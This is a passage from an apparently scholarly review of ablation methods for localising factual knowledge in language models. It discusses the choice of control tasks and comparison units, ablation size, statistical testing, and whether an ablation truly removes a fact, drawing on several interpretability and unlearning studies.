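Even when an ablation does broad damage, researchers who try enough control tasks will probably find one that it doesn't affect. If each control has a 10 per cent chance of being unaffected, perhaps because its facts are hard to disrupt, the chance that at least one of 20 independent controls is unaffected is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. If the researchers report only that one, the ablation will look very specific when it isn't.

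A less obvious mistake is to decide whether a control is related after seeing the results. If an ablation targeting knowledge of chief executives also lowers accuracy on film directors, researchers might say the control was related after all, because directors and chief executives are both people. They may well be right, but if they reclassify every control on which accuracy falls, no result could contradict the claim that the ablation is specific.

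Researchers should therefore choose the control tasks before running the targeted ablation, write down which ones they expect it to impair, and then report the results for all of them. If they expected performance on questions about directors to stay the same, a drop counts against the original claim. They can still propose that the units are involved in recalling people's names, but they need to test this new claim on new questions, such as questions about the names of composers or athletes.

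Researchers can still choose controls based on the intact model's performance, for instance to avoid floor effects or match answer margins, because these choices don't depend on the results of the targeted ablation.

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues' reasons for using capitals don't depend on the outcome either, but the main tables show only the control with the best result.

### Controls that helped to choose the units

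Control questions are also less informative if they were used to choose which units to remove. If a method searches for units that can be removed without harming answers about capitals, we should expect those answers to survive the removal. Liu and colleagues' search for relation-specific neurons had a mild form of this problem, since it favoured neurons that responded weakly to the other relations in the study. Bayazit and colleagues made protecting the controls an explicit goal of their search.

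They targeted groups of 11 to 40 related facts, such as that a chart is a kind of map. They gave each weight in the upper half of GPT-2's layers a score that determined whether to remove it. They then trained the scores to make the model unsure of the target facts, keep its predictions on control facts and Wikipedia text the same, and remove as few weights as possible.

The control facts, such as "a casserole is a dish", were of the same kind as the targets. The researchers included them because a search without them could succeed by suppressing everything in that format. They then repeated the search without the control facts to see how much these mattered. The table shows the resulting changes in perplexity, averaged over three groups of target facts in the smallest GPT-2.

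| Search | Target facts | Control facts | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| With control facts | +378 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Without control facts | +21,141 | +1,698 | +0.2 |

Including the control facts in the search reduced the damage to them about a thousandfold. They survived in the first row because the search was designed to preserve them, so their survival would be weak evidence if the researchers had tested only the facts used in training. The second row also shows how a far control can miss severe damage. The model now did very badly on facts in this format, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which the search was still designed to preserve, barely changed.

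Bayazit and colleagues avoided the most serious problem by setting some control facts aside for testing. For the targets taken from WordNet, a database of word meanings, they used 9,751 control facts in the search and 50 others in the test. Removing the weights the search selected hardly changed perplexity on those 50, whereas removing the same number of random weights raised it by 14.6. The search therefore protected more than the control facts it used.

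The test can also fail, which makes a pass more meaningful. Removing whole neurons instead of individual weights raised perplexity on the held-out WordNet facts by 22.2, compared with 8.3 for random neurons, even though the search was designed to protect such facts.

But the held-out facts are very similar to those used in the search. All the WordNet controls state that one thing is a kind of another. The researchers also excluded any fact that shared an entity with a target, so the controls can't show whether making a model forget that a chart is a map also makes it forget other facts about charts. Testing that would require held-out controls with the same entities but a different relation.

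The search seems to have fitted the controls a little too closely. When Bayazit and colleagues put back a few of the removed weights at random, perplexity on the control facts and Wikipedia text first got worse and improved only later, although one would expect steady improvement. They attribute this to slight overfitting, because the search had selected the remaining weights to suit the control tasks.

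Researchers may also use control questions to make smaller decisions. The search produced many versions of the model, and Bayazit and colleagues picked one that kept the damage to controls below a set limit. Someone might also choose how many neurons to ablate by checking when answers about capitals start to get worse. Any question that influences such a choice has become part of the search, so the final test needs different questions.

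### A worked choice for chief executives

Suppose researchers want to test whether certain units store the names of companies' chief executives. The six controls below cover most of the dimensions in this section's first table.

| Control | Example prompt | What it shares with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Founders of the same companies | "The founder of Walmart was" | Companies, people's names |
| Headquarters cities | "The headquarters of Nestlé are in" | Companies |
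| Heads of government | "The prime minister of Japan is" | Link to a current leader, people's names |
| Film directors | "The director of *Jaws* was" | People's names, answer margin |
| Capitals | "The capital of Kenya is" | Format and recall only |
| Reading task | "Ada Quill runs Norvale Steel. The chief executive of Norvale Steel is" | Relation, people's names, but not recall |

The control questions have to exclude founders who still run their companies, because those founders' names are also answers to the target questions. They also have to exclude companies whose names include their home city. The reading task uses invented companies so that the model can't answer from memory. The researchers match each question about a chief executive with a film whose director the intact model names with about the same margin.

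Heads of government are a useful control partly because, like chief executives, they change. The training text will contain several past answers to the same question, so the model has probably learned both kinds of fact less firmly than it has learned capital cities. To avoid disputes about dates, the researchers can keep only questions that the intact model answers correctly for a particular year.

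Suppose the targeted ablation removes most of the model's knowledge of who the chief executives are, while a comparison ablation does little harm. The table shows what to conclude from several patterns of results.

| Controls that fall as well | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| All six | The ablation did general damage, and the result says nothing about where the names are stored. |
| Reading task only | The model may no longer understand the question or be able to copy a name, so a loss of stored facts is unproven. |
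| Founders and headquarters | The units matter for knowledge of companies. |
| Founders only | The units matter for links between companies and people. |
| Heads of government only | The units matter for recalling who leads an organisation. |
| Founders, heads of government and directors | The units matter for recalling people's names. |
| All except capitals and the reading task | General damage is a serious possibility, because these two may simply be the sturdiest tasks. |
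| None | The ablation is specific to chief executives as far as these controls can show. |

Naming film directors is a particularly important control task because it has no connection with companies and its margins match those of the target task. If the model can still name directors after the ablation, neither fragility nor a general loss of names is a good explanation for its failure to name chief executives. Naming capitals can't replace this control, and mainly detects severe damage.

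If accuracy fell on the reading task but on no other control task, the result would be strange, since the model could still recall founders and directors. The model would most likely be having trouble with the phrase "chief executive". The researchers could check by replacing the phrase with "boss" in both the reading task and the target questions. If the model then names the real chief executives again, the ablation affected its understanding of the phrase and did not remove the names.

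Real results are likely to be less tidy than the table. Accuracy might fall by 80 points on chief executives, 40 on founders and headquarters, and 5 on everything else. This would suggest that the units matter for companies in general and perhaps more for their chief executives. Before claiming that the extra 40 points are specific to chief executives, the researchers would have to show that the founder and headquarters tasks are not just harder to disrupt. They would do this by matching the margins on those tasks to the target's, as they did for directors.

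## Which units should be ablated for comparison, and how many measurements are enough?

Even with good control tasks, the difference in differences depends on which other units the researchers switch off for comparison. Most studies, including the Bloomberg one, switch off an equal number of random units. Localisation methods pick atypical units, so a random set of the same size is rarely a fair match.

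### What equal numbers leave unequal

A few neurons can matter more to a model than thousands of others. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that are strongly active whatever the task, counting rows and columns of both attention and MLP matrices as neurons. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a sum in Chinese. They kept the neurons that were among the most active on all four, then zeroed the highest-ranked ones. They call these keystone neurons.

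The table shows accuracy in per cent for two models. The third row for each model shows accuracy after ablating the same number of neurons with the largest weights.

| Model and ablated neurons | MMLU | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, none | 71.3 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Random | 70.6 | 48.6 | 54.5 |
| Largest weights | 67.6 | 29.5 | 44.3 |
| Keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
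| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, none | 75.7 | 74.8 | 63.2 |
| Random | 74.5 | 68.8 | 62.7 |
| Largest weights | 45.2 | 10.8 | 20.0 |
| Keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the Llama model, the keystone set has 90 neurons, or 0.0072 per cent of the total. With these neurons ablated, the model scored zero on MMLU, far below chance, probably because it no longer produced answers in a form the scoring program could read.

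If a search for neurons that store knowledge about chief executives happened to select these neurons, B − A would look very good, and only a control task would reveal the problem.

Zeroing the neurons with the largest weights in the Qwen model lowered MMLU by 30 points and mathematics by 64, although nobody had selected them for any kind of knowledge. A localisation method could therefore easily beat a random comparison just because it tends to pick units with large weights.

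Ablating a random set of neurons isn't always harmless. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing 126 random neurons out of more than a million lowered accuracy in mathematics from 94.2 per cent to 63.8, while MMLU accuracy was 82.4 per cent, slightly higher than before. With mathematics as the target and MMLU as the control, these randomly chosen neurons would seem specific to mathematics.

The effect of zeroing random neurons also depends on which kind of matrix they come from. Ji and colleagues tested one kind at a time in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zeroing attention keys lowered the mathematics score by 12 points, whereas zeroing the same number of rows in the first MLP matrix raised it by almost 2. One likely reason is that the model has far fewer attention keys, so the same number is a larger share of them. At a minimum, researchers should draw comparison units from the same layers and kinds of matrix as the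 targeted units, in the same proportions.

### Matching the size of the disturbance

An MLP neuron with activation a and value vector v adds av to the residual stream, so zeroing the neuron shifts the stream by −av, which has length |a||v|. Matching comparison neurons on this product makes their shifts equally long, whereas matching on weight norm equalises only |v| and matching on activation equalises only |a|.

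Several neurons in one layer can still produce a larger total shift than others that match them individually, because their contributions add up as vectors. If k neurons each contribute a vector of length 1, and any two of these vectors have a cosine similarity of c, the total has length

√(k + k(k − 1)c)

For 100 neurons, the total is 10 if their directions are unrelated (c = 0) and 33 if c is 0.1. The Bloomberg search picked vectors that resemble the same word, so the values it found probably resemble one another. Random values with equal weights and activations would shift the list much less. This may be one reason zeroing a selected 1 per cent of the values in OPT-6.7B wrecked the model, while zeroing a random 1 per cent did not.

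A study of program code shows how much the usual size of a unit's activations can affect the outcome. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) looked for neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B that respond to particular Python elements, such as the "for" loop. To score each neuron for that element, Wilam took its response to a real loop, subtracted its response to the word "for" elsewhere, such as in a comment, and divided the difference by the neuron's ordinary variation at that kind of position in a program. The set for each element was the top-scoring 5 per cent of the model's 147,456 MLP neurons.

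Wilam then zeroed each set and measured the model's loss where Python's grammar fixes the next token. Loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right token. In the fully trained model, the median rise in loss over 16 elements was 0.40 more than for random sets of the same size, so the probability fell by a further third. With a cruder unit, the neuron's variation over all positions together, the figure was 0.73. The cruder method had a larger effect because it also picked neurons whose activity is merely large at that position. A larger effect than that of ablating random sets is therefore poor evidence that one localisation method is better than another, unless the comparison also accounts for activity.

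Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, did match the size of the shift. They worked with features instead of neurons. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to express a model's internal state as a sum of a few such features. To test whether a model uses the same features when it answers directly and when it writes out its reasoning first, they removed the features active in both cases and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

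It fell substantially. Removing an equal number of random features that were active only in the direct answer had almost no effect, nor did removing random features whose loss changed the internal state by the same magnitude. The size of the change therefore can't explain the result on its own. But removing the same number of the most active features did slightly more harm than removing the shared ones. Wang and colleagues take the small difference as evidence of how important the shared features are. It could also mean that the shared features matter mainly because they include most of the most active features.

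In the chief executive example, a strict comparison would zero neurons that the search ranked low but that are in the same layers, are just as active on the same questions, and shift the running list equally far. If the model still gives the executives' names, greater activity is no longer a good explanation for the effect of the targeted ablation.

### Units picked for another question

Researchers can't match the comparison units to the localised units on every property, and may not know which properties matter. They can avoid part of the problem by picking the comparison units with the same localisation method, applied to a different question. Any general bias in the method, such as towards large weights or late layers, then affects both sets of units.

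Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, made this comparison in two recent models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In a mixture-of-experts model, many small networks called experts replace each MLP block, and a router picks a few of them for every token. In both models, the router picks 8 of 128 experts in each such layer. The unit of ablation is a whole expert, which is much larger than a neuron.

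The researchers asked each factual question in 12 to 42 languages. A model often answered correctly in only some of them, so they looked for experts that the router used more in those languages. To avoid experts used for every question, they excluded the first and last few layers and the roughly 5 per cent of all experts that were heavily used across many questions. They kept at most 25 of roughly 6,000 experts per question, with an average of about 20 in GLM and 17 in Qwen.

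They then switched off the experts for a question and asked it again. The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong.

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Picked for the question itself | 48.0 | 35.5 |
| Picked for another question | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Random | 5.0 | 4.4 |

Ablating experts picked for another question disrupted only 2 to 3 points more answers than ablating random experts did. If the method had mostly found experts that the model needs for any factual question, the values in the middle row would be nearly as high as those in the top row.

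The shuffling also deals with fragility. Bandarkar and colleagues paired the questions so that no set of experts served twice as a comparison. In the notation of the first section, the targeted loss on question i is sᵢ + GᵢFᵢ, and the loss with another question's experts is GⱼFᵢ. Every question and every set of experts counts once in each average. The difference between the averages is then the mean of s plus the covariance of G and F, which is positive if the more fragile questions also happen to get the more destructive sets. A comparison between chief executives and capitals lacks this balance, because one task is always the target and the other always the control.

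This comparison calls for some caution. The researchers adjusted the list of excluded experts partly by looking at how it affected the shuffled comparison, so they did not choose the units entirely independently of it. More seriously, the selection method ensured that the targeted experts were in use on the question, whereas the others may have been mostly idle. The router gives each token to only one expert in sixteen, and switching off an idle expert changes nothing. Experts picked for a question about stone tools may hardly be active on one about football. A stricter comparison would switch off experts that the router used just as much on the same question, but equally in the successful and the failed languages.

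### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

The value that replaces an activation can matter as much as the choice of units. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on questions about capitals, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers because zeroing them reduced the answer margin. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers changed almost nothing. The effect also held on ten new questions, where the margin fell by 24 per cent.

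When Yavuz instead gave the 12 neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, or the average of those values, the margin barely changed. The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question. They had a typical size of 2.53 but differed from their average by only about 0.12, so zeroing them changed them about twenty times as much as replacing them with the average did. The model depends on this nearly constant signal, but there is no sign that it contains information about Paris.

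These neurons never output zero on normal text, so the harm may come from the zeroing itself, a problem described in the first section. This damage can affect answers to any question, including the control questions, so zeroing may hide real specificity as well as make neurons appear to store knowledge they don't.

Replacing an activation with its average may give the model a value that never occurs in practice, such as 5 for a neuron that is always at either 0 or 10. Activations taken from another question do occur in practice, but they carry information about that question. If researchers replace an activation from a question about the head of Citigroup with one from a question about the head of Ford, the model may start to favour the head of Ford, and the wrong answer then reflects added misinformation as well as lost knowledge. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, uses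 the constant that minimises the ablated model's average loss, so that as little of the harm as possible comes from the replacement itself.

The texts that supply the replacement values also affect what the ablation can detect. Suppose a group of neurons responds to questions about any company's chief executive. Replacement values from other questions about chief executives would preserve this response, so the ablation would seem to do nothing. Values from questions about capitals would remove it. But if the control task also asks about capitals, those values would be close to normal for that task, and the ablation would probably do little to control performance even if the neurons mattered for it. It is safer to take the replacement values from ordinary text that belongs to neither task.

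Different ablation methods sometimes give similar results. Yavuz also tested two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and selected 12 neurons for each. In Qwen3-1.7B, setting these neurons to zero reduced the margin by about as much as setting them to their values from another question. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ji and colleagues replaced the keystone neurons' activations with averages from their prompts, and accuracy still fell to zero, so the collapse in that model was not merely a side effect of zeroing.

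In the mixture-of-experts study, Bandarkar and colleagues gave the unwanted experts the lowest router score instead of zeroing them. The router then picked other experts in their place and adjusted the weights of the chosen experts to add up to 1 as usual. This keeps the layer's output in a fairly normal range.

### Why one ablation size is not enough

Ji and colleagues also zeroed increasing numbers of random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of these numbers. The last column treats mathematics as if it were the target and MMLU the control.

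| Random neurons zeroed | Mathematics | MMLU | Fall in mathematics minus fall in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6 | 71.3 | 0 |
| 1,408 | 47.8 | 70.5 | 1.0 |
| 4,288 | 40.4 | 69.8 | 7.7 |
| 11,392 | 10.6 | 51.8 | 19.5 |
| 43,136 | 0 | 21.4 | −0.3 |
| 144,064 | 0 | 0 | −21.7 |

None of these neurons is specifically connected to mathematics, yet the apparent specificity rises from 1 point to almost 20, disappears, and then turns strongly negative. The mathematics score falls first because that task is more fragile. Once it reaches zero, it can't fall further, while the MMLU score keeps falling. Researchers who test a single ablation size may therefore get a result from any part of this curve, and those who test several and report the best will tend to report the peak.

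A better approach is to test a range of ablation sizes and plot accuracy on the target against accuracy on the control, with separate curves for targeted and comparison ablations. If the two kinds differ only in how much general damage they do, their points lie on the same curve, but targeted ablations reach a given level of damage at a smaller size. If targeted ablations leave accuracy on chief executives much lower at the same accuracy on capitals, they do a different kind of damage. The earlier comparison of 0.1 per cent of targeted keys with 2 per cent of random ones used two points from such a plot.

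The plot also makes it less important to match the strength of the two ablations in advance. But if accuracy on capitals stays at 100 per cent throughout, every point lies on the same vertical line, and it would be better to plot answer margins instead of accuracy.

### How many random sets?

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues ablated five random sets of units in the smaller models, each drawn with a different seed, but only one set in models with more than 10 billion weights. Whether five sets are enough depends on how much random sets differ from one another.

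Random sets of neurons can differ a great deal in how much harm their ablation does. Wilam found that a few random sets did far more harm than the rest in the later stages of training, because they included neurons that the model depends on heavily. The spread between sets kept growing as the number of sets increased, so it never became stable enough to use as a unit of measurement. If one random set in twenty is highly destructive, five draws will miss all such sets 77 per cent of the time, and a single draw will miss them 95 per cent of the time.

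The keystone neurons may explain this long tail. A random set of 1,408 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about a one in ten chance of containing at least one of the 90. It is unclear whether removing just one does much harm, because the published results come from removing them together. If it does, a few random sets would cause far more damage than the rest, which would produce the long tail.

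A permutation test over sets of units doesn't require any assumption about the shape of this distribution. The researchers calculate the specificity of the targeted set, which is the harm to the target minus the harm to the control, and do the same for R random sets. If m of the random sets score at least as high, then

p = (1 + m) / (1 + R)

With R random sets, p can't be lower than 1/(1 + R), even if none of them does as well. With five seeds this minimum is 1/6, or about 0.17, so the test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, which takes at least 19 random sets. An 80-point effect with five closely grouped seeds is still persuasive, but only if we assume that more seeds would give similar results.

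Using specificity should also shorten the tail, because a random set that damages the whole model badly harms the target but also harms the control, so it no longer stands out.

The test only compares the targeted units with the pool the random sets came from. If the researchers draw the random sets from all layers and the targeted units come from late ones, a tiny p-value may mean only that late layers are more sensitive. Drawing hundreds of random sets from all layers wouldn't correct for this mismatch.

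Wilam compared the neurons for each of the 16 Python elements with 320 random sets, measuring only the harm to the target. In the fully trained model, the neurons for 8 elements did more harm than every random set, so each of the 8 had the smallest possible p-value, 1/321, or about 0.003115. Running 16 tests raises the chance of a false alarm, which the Holm correction controls by ordering the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most 0.05/16, the next at most 0.05/15, and so on until one fails. All 8 passed, but 320 random sets were barely enough, since 0.05/16 is 0.003125. With 200 sets, the smallest possible p-value would have been 1/201, or about 0.005, and no element could have passed.

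The method may still have worked for the other elements. Fourteen of the 16 chosen sets did more harm when ablated than the average random set, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.002). The evidence that the method finds useful neurons in general is therefore stronger than the evidence for many individual elements.

Correcting for multiple comparisons matters even more for a matrix of tasks and ablations. In Liu and colleagues' matrix of twelve relations, about seven of the off-diagonal cells would look significant by chance at a threshold of 0.05.

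### How many questions?

The number of questions limits what a control task can show, however many random sets the researchers use. As noted earlier, the decimals in the Bloomberg study's scores for the OPT model with 66 billion weights suggest that its control for chief executives had only about eleven questions. If so, the score of 81.82 means nine correct answers out of eleven, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 52 to 95 per cent by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. The interval for eight out of eleven is about 43 to 90 per cent. Both intervals are too wide to show much about how well the model's knowledge of capitals survived.

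Even a perfect score is weak evidence when the control task has few questions. The lower end of Wilson's interval for n correct answers out of n is n/(n + 3.84), which is 74 per cent for 11 questions and 98 per cent for 200. To claim that at least 95 per cent of the control answers survived, researchers need at least 73 questions if every answer is correct, and more if any are wrong.

The same applies to the difference in differences. With 200 questions in each task, the invented figures in the first section give a value of 60 points with a margin of error of about 9. With eleven control questions, the margin grows to about 23. These margins treat the four scores as independent. Accounting for the use of the same questions in both ablations usually narrows the interval.

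McNemar's test uses this pairing to compare two ablations on the same questions. It ignores questions that both ablated models get right or both get wrong. Suppose the model answers 24 questions about chief executives correctly after the comparison ablation but incorrectly after the targeted one, and 8 the other way round. If the two ablations were equally harmful, each of these 32 questions would be equally likely to fall into either group. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.007.

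Ablation studies need to compare the right pair of conditions. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested a claim that a handful of neurons influence whether a model gives false answers. They zeroed nine such neurons in Gemma 3 4B and asked the model 500 trivia questions, repeating the experiment with five seeds. Accuracy fell from 49.6 per cent to 47.2 per cent, and McNemar's test gave p < 0.001.

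That test compared the ablated model with the intact one. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2 per cent, so zeroing the targeted neurons lowered it by only 1 point more, or five questions in 500. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the effect goes beyond the random baseline, but they would need to test the targeted ablation against the random one to show that.

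The results for the second model, MedGemma 4B, give more reason for doubt. The targeted ablation lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points (p = 0.026), while the random ablation raised it by 1.8 points. Since ablating random neurons can shift the score twice as much as ablating the targeted ones, a small p-value against the intact model is weak evidence that the targeted neurons store biomedical knowledge.

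McNemar's test also leaves out the variation between random sets. It can show that a targeted ablation did more harm than one particular random ablation on questions like these, but another random set might do more or less harm. The permutation test over unit sets covers that variation, but not how the results would change with new questions. Researchers can estimate that by repeatedly resampling the questions and recalculating the difference in differences. A study that generalises to other units and other questions needs both the permutation test and the resampling.

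A non-significant drop on the control task isn't enough to show that an ablation spared the capitals. With eleven questions, accuracy could fall by 20 points without coming near significance. Researchers who want to claim this should decide beforehand how large a loss they would consider negligible, perhaps 5 points, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that threshold.

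## Does passing the test show that the knowledge is gone?

Suppose an ablation study passes every check so far. The ablated model can no longer say who runs Citigroup or other large companies, comparison ablations do little harm, and all the control answers survive. Someone could draw any of three conclusions about Citigroup:

- The model fails the questions in the test.
- The model fails every way of asking who runs Citigroup, including multiple choice and true-or-false statements.
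- The model's weights no longer hold the name.

When an ablation lowers the score on the target task but not on the controls, the result supports a conclusion only about the questions in the test. Zeroing a weight destroys whatever it held, but the name may not have been there. The zeroed weights may have helped the model handle this kind of question about this company. Other weights may also hold a second copy of the name, which the model uses when the question is asked differently. In the mixture-of-experts study by Bandarkar and colleagues, for example, the model lost only 69 of 381 facts in every language. Suppressed knowledge can also resurface later.

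A score far below chance isn't necessarily better evidence of removal than a score at chance. An ablated model might pick the right name from four options only 5 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25 per cent. If it is still choosing among the options, it probably retains some information about which one is right.

### The same fact in different formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a model needs the same units for a fact across different question formats. They studied four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and five relations, such as countries' official languages and companies' headquarters. The formats were open questions, fill-in-the-blank, four-option multiple choice, picking the wrong one of two options, and judging whether a statement was true. Some relations also had two-step questions, such as asking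 for the official language of the country that contains a certain landmark. The researchers kept only facts on which the model performed well in every format.

For each combination of a fact and a format, they trained a mask, which is a set of on-off switches with one switch for every MLP neuron and attention head. The training looked for a small set of units that met three criteria:

- Necessity: without these units, the probability of the right answer falls to chance.
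- Sufficiency: these units carry enough information to restore the answer. The researchers replaced "France" in the prompt with a placeholder such as "xx", then gave the units the activations they had on the original prompt. The model should now answer as if it could see the word "France".
- Specificity: removing the units doesn't affect the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format.

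The masks were trained on five wordings of each question and tested on two others. A quarter of the other facts were also set aside to test specificity within the format.

For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a format's units lowered accuracy on the targeted fact in that format by 29 to 89 per cent of its original value. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 per cent. In the sufficiency test, the units recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the accuracy the model lost when the placeholder hid the country. The largest model, Gemma-2-27B, showed the same pattern in the two relations tested, with drops of 10 to 93 per cent on the target and at most 2 per cent elsewhere.

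The smaller drops are stronger evidence than they look. They mostly came from questions where the model had to identify which of two options was wrong. Guessing gets half of these right, so a model that had lost the fact completely would lose only about half its accuracy.

### Is there still a shared store?

Elhelo and colleagues argue that their results rule out an alternative explanation, in which the model keeps its facts in one shared store and reads from it with separate machinery for each format. If that were so, damage to the shared store should harm a fact in every format, and damage to one format's machinery should harm every fact in that format, but they observed neither effect.

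But the search was partly designed to find specific units. If a shared store exists, removing its units would impair recall of the fact in several formats, so the search would have avoided them. The results are therefore good evidence that some units are specific to both a fact and a format, but much weaker evidence that no shared store exists alongside them. The researchers also acknowledge that they don't know how many sets of units can support the same fact.

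The overlap between formats needs similar caution. The main experiment required separate sets of units for different formats. Without this rule, the neurons for a fact in two formats still had an average overlap of only 0.05, where 1 would mean identical sets, compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers. The formats therefore share few neurons, though about twelve times as many as expected by chance, and the specificity goal had discouraged sharing.

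The held-out tests used new wordings and new facts but no new formats. Leaving one format out of the search, as with Liu and colleagues' relations, would make the test fairer. Researchers could also exclude the first set of units and repeat the search. If they find a second set that the model needs for the same fact and format, the first set was not the only one that mattered.

In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on this search, the researchers followed two OLMo-3 models through training. If all formats draw on a shared store, then once a model can retrieve a fact in one format and can handle a second format, it should also be able to retrieve the fact in the second. This prediction failed for 47.9 per cent of 1,031 combinations of facts and formats in the 7-billion-weight model, and for 50.3 per cent in the 32-billion-weight model.

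These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers counted a model as able to handle a format once it reliably retrieved 25 per cent of the facts in that format. A model that only just met this threshold could fail to retrieve the other three-quarters because the format was hard for it, even if it stored each fact only once.

### Reasoning brings back some answers

The ablated models could also recover facts by writing out their reasoning before answering. On questions about which country a landmark is in, ablating a format's units lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent, depending on the format, when the model answered directly. Accuracy fell by only 12 to 30 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first.

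Elhelo and colleagues suspected that the reasoning draws on units that the model normally uses for other formats. For example, a model that has to choose among four countries might first write a sentence saying where the landmark is, as if it were answering an open question. To test this, they ablated another format's units and, for each fact, recorded the result for the format whose ablation did the most harm. Direct answers lost at most 8 per cent of their accuracy, but answers after reasoning lost 11 to 31 per cent.

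That fits the explanation, although a long answer also gives the damage more chances to cause an error. Either way, a model that fails a short question may still produce the fact if it can reason first. To show that the model can't retrieve the fact at all, a study also has to test it with reasoning allowed.

### When another format is a control, and when it is a target

These results complicate the choice of near controls, because whether the same fact in another format counts as a control depends on what the researchers claim to have found. The table shows what should happen after an ablation that targets a model's knowledge of Brazil's official language.

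| Question | If the units serve only open questions about this fact | If the units are the only store of this fact |
|---|---|---|
| Open question in a new wording | Falls | Falls |
| Multiple choice with "Portuguese" as an option | Survives | Falls |
| "The official language of Brazil is Portuguese", true or false | Survives | Falls |
| The official language of Japan, as an open question | Survives | Survives |
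| The capital of Brazil, as an open question | Survives | Survives |

The ablations of OLMo-2-7B met the standard in the middle column but not the one in the last column, because the model still answered correctly when tested on the fact in other formats. A study that doesn't specify which claim it is testing could present the same multiple-choice score as evidence of either precision or incomplete removal.

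Researchers who claim that a model has lost a fact altogether should report its accuracy in the format where it does best, as well as its average accuracy across formats. If accuracy falls to chance in four formats but stays at 95 per cent in the fifth, anyone who asks in the fifth format can still get the answer.

### Do the neurons depend on the question?

Even within one format, different wordings may involve different neurons. In *Knowledge Localization: Mission Not Accomplished? Enter Query Localization!*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) challenged the assumption that each fact has its own small set of neurons and found facts that do not fit it. They proposed that the neurons a method finds belong to the query, meaning the particular question asked, and that attention helps select which neurons contribute to the answer.

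The masks of Elhelo and colleagues did work on new wordings within a format, but this is consistent with the model using a somewhat different set of units for each wording, because a mask can include units that matter for several of them. Both studies are a reason not to treat neurons found with one question as the place where the model stores the fact.

### Facts or patterns of expression?

A more basic objection is that these neurons may not hold facts at all. Dai, Dong and colleagues, who erased relations from BERT in the earlier study, called the neurons they found "knowledge neurons". Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same localisation method to grammar.

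One study used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in whether a word such as "those" agrees with its noun, as it does in "Carl cures those horses". In BERT, the method found one neuron that contributed to "this" and "that" but not to "these" and "those", and another with the opposite pattern. Switching off either neuron changed the probabilities of singular and plural words. So the method that found neurons for facts worked just as well for grammatical agreement.

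Niu and colleagues also found that suppressing such neurons usually shifted the probabilities of answers without changing which one ranked highest. They then tested whether edits carried over to other statements that should also change. For example, an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada should also make the model give Rome as Canada's capital, and an edit that changes who treats a toothache should also change who treats tooth pain. The ROME editing method failed both kinds of test. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which make certain words more likely in certain contexts, and that these patterns are not knowledge.

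One reasonable reply is that the grammar results show that the method finds other things besides facts, but they don't show that the neurons it finds for facts are unrelated to those facts. Another is that the test of reversed statements may be too strict. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2024) found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. If an ordinary model can learn a fact in only one direction, an edit that works in one direction may have changed everything the model had stored about that fact. The failure on synonyms is harder to explain this way.

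Some of the disagreement is about what "knowledge" means, which no experiment can settle. But an ablation study can test whether a model has lost a fact or has only become less likely to produce a particular word. If an ablation stops the model from answering "Portuguese" to questions about Portugal and Angola as well as Brazil, it may only have suppressed the word. For chief executives, the reading task from the earlier worked example could give the leaders of the invented companies the same names as the real chief executives. A model that can copy a name from the prompt but can't recall it for the real company hasn't lost the ability to produce the name.

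### Testing models whose storage location is known

An ordinary model comes with no independent record of where a fact is stored. If researchers check one localisation method against another, the two may agree only because both make the same mistake. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing where the facts would be stored before the model learned them.

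The researchers used 1,200 invented people with details such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers, and divided them into six groups. They gave each group its own random 5 per cent of a model's eligible weights, choosing the weights individually. All weights were eligible except those in the input embeddings, normalisation and the last two layers. The researchers then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Text about a person changed only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight.

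They next used three existing unlearning methods to try to make the models forget details about people in three groups and retain details about the other three. AlphaEdit edits layers that earlier work had identified as important for facts. MemFlex chooses which parts of the model to train using gradients, which measure how changing each weight would affect the answers. SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely without first locating where the knowledge is stored. A fourth method, OracleGrad, was given the correct location and could change only the weights there.

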